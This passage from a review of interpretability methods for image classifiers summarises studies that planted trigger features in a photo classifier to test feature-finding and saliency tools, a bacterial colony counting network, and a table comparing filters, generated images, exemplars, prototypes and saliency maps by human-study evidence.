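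In the tests described so far, nobody knew exactly which features the networks used, except perhaps in the husky test. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting twelve features in a photograph classifier. Each feature tended to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. For example, it often labelled a picture containing a fork as a cicada. Some features were small inserted pictures, such as a smiley, some were everyday objects, and others were visual styles, such as wood grain.

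The study tested nine methods of generating or selecting images that might reveal these features. For each feature, participants saw ten images and chose from eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. There were 1,000 participants, with 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

On average, no single method helped people find the features more than half the time. The best methods either generated patches that pushed many photographs towards the wrong label or searched real images for similar patches. Feature visualisation with frequencies, introduced in 2017, showed no clear success. Nobody could reliably identify the visual styles with any method.

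Casper and colleagues compared images generated for the output unit of the wrong label with images generated for the ten hidden units that most increased that output. The images for the hidden units helped people less. The researchers suggest that networks usually recognise a feature through several units together, and that images for single units also show many irrelevant things. A display of the highest-ranked channels behind a concept could have the same problems, even if the ranking is right.

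Casper and colleagues tested sixteen saliency methods automatically, without showing the maps to people. They used 100 photographs that each contained one of the inserted pictures, and measured how well each map matched the picture's known position. This should be easier than finding an unknown feature, because the feature is already in the image. Most methods still struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, beat it consistently. Many of the maps therefore highlighted the wrong pixels, but the test did not measure how people would have done with them.

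A later competition used the same classifier. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the best earlier result as 49% and reports that one entry using a fine-tuned image generator set a new record. The classifier also contained four secret features, all everyday objects such as a spoon and a carrot. Two of the five teams identified all four, one of them with a method that produces words instead of pictures. Visual styles remained hard to find. Planted features are probably easier to find than natural faults, because networks tend to learn them very strongly.

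In a small illustration in their course paper, Gandini and Genoni added a misleading shortcut to the MNIST handwritten digits, and test accuracy on this version was only 34%. Maps from Integrated Gradients and LIME showed that the model relied on the shortcut. On ordinary MNIST, they found maps from these methods more interpretable than the explanations from their SENN, but this was mainly their own qualitative judgement, not a test with participants.

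### One bacterial colony classifier, explained in several ways

In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) applied several explanation methods to one network, MicrobiaNet, though they judged the results themselves. MicrobiaNet estimates how many bacterial colonies, from one to six, are in a picture of a cluster. The researchers wanted to know why, in one validation set, it recognised 98% of single colonies but only 26% of clusters of five.

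The kernel visualisations were generated images, not pictures of the weights. Images for the first layer showed simple textures, and those for one channel in the last convolutional layer showed red blobs that vaguely resembled colonies. None clearly showed what the network had learned about the shape or size of colonies. But Zheng and colleagues looked only at the first six channels in each layer, out of 370 channels in total, and did not rank them by contribution, so they may have missed more informative ones.

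**Activation maps.** Grad-CAM's maps overlapped little with the colonies, while those from a variant called Eigen-CAM matched their position best. That match does little to explain the counting errors, because Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the feature maps without using the score for any class, so it can't show why the network chose three over four. The images also had everything except the cluster masked out, so the difficulty, as with the foxes, was knowing what to look for rather than where to look.

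Plots of the network's outputs provided the main insight. They showed each image as a point on a plane. Single colonies, pairs and specks of dirt formed separate groups, while clusters of three to six colonies overlapped almost completely. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these clusters look too similar to tell apart. The plots fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because a better network might still separate the images.

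The researchers also tested the rival explanation that MicrobiaNet had been trained on too few large clusters. They retrained it with equal numbers of images in each class, and its overall score (F1) fell from 0.82 to 0.76. This suggests the imbalance was not the main problem, but balancing the classes also meant discarding about three quarters of the training images, which could have hidden a benefit.

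### No user test of raw filters

No published study appears to have shown people a network's raw filters and tested what they could do with them. *HIVE* focused on explanations of individual decisions, so it left out methods that explain a trained network as a whole, which would include filter displays. The nearest study is *CNN Explainer* (2020), which observed 16 students using an interactive tool to learn about convolutional networks. It tested how well the tool worked for teaching, not whether filters can explain what a particular network has learned.

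The comparison between filters and other explanations therefore rests on technical arguments, mainly that a filter in a hidden layer means little unless you know what its input channels respond to. *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (2020) calls displaying filters a rudimentary method and argues that filters in deeper layers provide almost no interpretable information.

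These arguments suggest that people would do badly with unlabelled hidden filters, but leave open how they would do if the display also labelled the input channels and showed the concept's readout maps. Colin and colleagues' method could test this on a single SENN concept. All groups would see a few digits with their concept values. One group would also see the labelled filters and readout maps, another would see exemplars, and a third would see the filters and readout maps of a different concept as a sham. Everyone would then predict which of two new digits has the higher concept value.

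A second task could come from *DisParQ* (2026). Participants saw a visualisation of a learned concept and had to choose which of four marked regions in a new image was the one where the model had detected that concept. The same task would work for a filter and a handwritten digit.

The best evidence on exemplars comes from the single-channel tests described earlier. People can also label exemplars. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), raters judged whether a description fitted fifteen images with highlighted patches. They agreed most on descriptions of units in the last convolutional layer, while textures were harder to describe.

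| Explanation | Question it answers | Scope | Main failure | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Which weights does the network apply? | The same for all images | Hidden weights mean little without labels for their input channels | None found; technical arguments only |
| Generated images | What activates a unit or output most strongly? | One unit or output, at the top of its range | The picture also depends on how it was made | 82% correct in predicting a channel (chance 50%), in Borowski and colleagues; at best 49% in finding planted features (chance 12.5%), in the 2023 study by Casper and colleagues |
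| Exemplars | Which real images activate it most strongly? | One unit or concept, in one dataset | The viewer has to guess which shared property matters | 92% correct in predicting a channel, in the same test by Borowski and colleagues |
| Prototypes | Which learned cases does the network compare an image with? | Networks that use prototypes | The network and the viewer may disagree about what is similar | ProtoPNet: 54.5% picked the right species (chance 25%), but 53.6% of wrong predictions seemed correct, in Kim and colleagues |
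| Saliency maps | Where in this image is the evidence? | One image and one output | They show where to look but not what matters there | Helped people predict a network in two of three tasks, in Colin and colleagues; with Grad-CAM, 67.2% of wrong predictions seemed correct, in Kim and colleagues |
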